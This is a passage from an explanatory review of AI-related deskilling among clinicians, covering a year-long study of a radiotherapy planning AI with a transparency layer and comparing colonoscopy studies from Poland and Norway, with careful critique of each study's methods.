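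Such a record is an explanation in the sense that it helps people judge how far to rely on a plan. But it doesn't give the AI's reasons, so it would not have satisfied the clinician who said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway."

Clinicians said the layer helped them decide when to trust RadPlan. Colleagues' notes included information unavailable to the AI, such as visa restrictions that limited a patient's treatment options. Some people became suspicious of their own quick approvals after seeing colleagues overrule the AI, and two said that seeing this had improved their manual skills. A physicist enjoyed watching colleagues fix the AI's mistakes because "it reassures me that I am still needed".

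These are opinions about the layer. The researchers logged how people used RadPlan, but they do not report how often clinicians edited or rejected its plans before and after the change. The dosimetrists who reported slower manual planning did so in the ninth month, several months after the layer's introduction. Perhaps they would have lost more skill without it, but the study had no comparison group without the layer. Ehsan and colleagues accept that the layer did not solve the whole problem.

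Only clinicians could see the records, and the hospital kept them apart from performance data to prevent surveillance. But one oncologist's team chose to use them as evidence against a staff cut. He said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. That is a good reason to keep people checking plans. Using the records this way also gives clinicians an incentive to overrule the AI and write down why, so a rise in recorded overrides would not necessarily mean that their judgement had improved.

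### Warning signs of skill loss

The researchers and clinicians drew up a framework for noticing skill loss early, containing it and rebuilding the skill. These are some of its warning signs and responses.

| Warning sign | Immediate response | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| One-click approval of a borderline plan | A colleague reviews the plan without AI | Record the override and ask another clinician for their reasons |
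| Approval without a written reason | A second clinician has to justify the plan | Save the reviewer's name and reasons |
| AI-written code that nobody edited | Two programmers review it without AI | Record the override |

The framework also suggests regular practice without AI and a list of tasks that people should never automate. One oncologist had a personal rule to do a review without AI after three instant approvals in a row.

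The warning signs measure reliance, not skill. If nine in ten of an AI's drafts need no changes, a careful reviewer who edits only the flawed ones will still leave any three in a row unedited about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone whose skill has faded might study every draft for ten minutes and still miss the flaws. To validate the signs, researchers would have to test whether people who show more of them do worse without the AI.

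Ehsan and colleagues checked the framework in two workshops, one with seven health professionals new to the study and one with ten people from software engineering. Each group wrote a scenario and applied the framework to it. In the software scenario, an AI assistant writes tax code that passes its tests but rounds pennies the wrong way. A junior engineer adds the code without reviewing it, and a senior colleague notices the mistake late. The group identified the warning signs, and one of its proposals was that people should write critical financial code themselves.

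This shows that people in another profession could understand the framework and use it on a story they made up. The improvements at the end of each scenario were also imaginary, and nobody tested anyone's coding. One engineer said of the routines, "The moment it becomes ceremony, we've lost." Participants doubted that the routines would last unless they were built into existing work.

### What the interviews can establish

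The study is valuable because it followed real work for a year and found concerns that did not appear in the hospital's own figures. It cannot show how much skill people lost or whether RadPlan was the cause. It had no comparison group of clinicians working without the tool, and the first workshop and interviews took place after the tool was introduced, so people described their earlier skills from memory.

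The evidence that unease grew is also less direct than it looks. The researchers held 24 interviews and marked 24 participants as interviewed, so each person was apparently interviewed only once. Some of the contrast between early and late interviews may therefore reflect differences between the people interviewed. Many of the same people returned for the workshops, but they heard one another's worries there, which may have influenced their own views.

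The researchers' questions may have encouraged worried answers. Interviewers asked how sharp people's intuition felt and looked for signs such as faster approvals. In the third workshop, participants marked passages in the records where approvals seemed too quick and labelled each as either a hidden early effect or evidence of lasting harm. The researchers mention no label for a quick approval that was reasonable. They also designed the remedy and asked its users about it themselves, which could have made the answers more favourable.

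The closest thing to a skill test was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They took longer than they used to, but the researchers give no times from before or after. Planning in front of colleagues and researchers may also have slowed them down.

Similar worries are common elsewhere. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, nearly half feared that software for outlining organs would weaken trainees' grasp of anatomy. Yet 92 per cent of those who used the software found it helpful. The survey did not test anyone's skills.

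### Measured skill in colonoscopy

Better evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did in the three months before the AI arrived with those they did on AI-free days in the three months after.

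The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had become less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI.

This study also had no comparison group that never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

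The examinations done with the AI suggest another cause. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived, although not significantly so after adjustment. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Loss of skill could have too, if the endoscopists searched less carefully even when they had help.

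Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
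|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a final rate between about 23 and 31 per cent, so the study cannot rule out a fall of five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

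Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure would also not show a decline in spotting very small growths. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

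*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance. Its nine main studies include the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

### Testing planners without the AI

Researchers could measure planning skill as directly as polyp detection. *An assessment of skill erosion on high‐dose rate brachytherapy treatment planning* measured this skill for a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. Twelve planners produced 216 plans. On 10 of 19 measures, planners not currently doing this work varied more than those who were, although the effects were small. An experienced physician also rated 48 of the plans without knowing who had made them. The study examined time away from the task and did not involve AI, but the same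 method would work for RadPlan's users.

Such a test has to control for the difficulty of the cases. In *Quantitative Comparison of Knowledge-Based and Manual Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapy Planning*, three dosimetrists each planned the same five cases. Their average quality scores differed by at most about 7 points (136.6 to 143.8), but each dosimetrist's own scores had a standard deviation of about 19 across the cases. A slightly easier set of cases in the second test could hide a loss of skill. Years of experience can't replace the test, because *A Special Report on 2019 International Planning Competition* found almost no correlation between experience and plan quality.

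The hospital could have introduced RadPlan at its five sites at different times. It could have tested planners at every site before the first one received the tool and every three months afterwards, using the sites still waiting to see how scores change without it. It could also have staggered the social transparency layer to find out whether it protects skill. Ehsan and colleagues recommend that future pilots compare teams with and without their framework and check people's manual skills.

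The test should cover more than drafting plans by hand. *Advancing treatment planning to promote equity through AI and automation*, an editorial on medical physics, argues that AI changes expertise without removing it, as professionals move from building plans to supervising the systems that build them. On this view, slower manual planning may be acceptable. Suppose a plan took 100 minutes before the tool and takes 85 with it, but after a year a plan made without it takes 110. The hospital saves 15 minutes on each plan made with the tool and loses 10 on each made without it, so it still saves time overall if it can use the tool for more than 40 per cent of plans.

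That calculation assumes that the plans are equally good. A supervisor still has to recognise a bad plan, and the oncologist with the rusting intuition thought he was losing that ability. Researchers could test it by mixing old plans with known faults among sound ones and asking clinicians which they would approve. They would need to count both the faulty plans that clinicians approve and the sound ones that clinicians reject.
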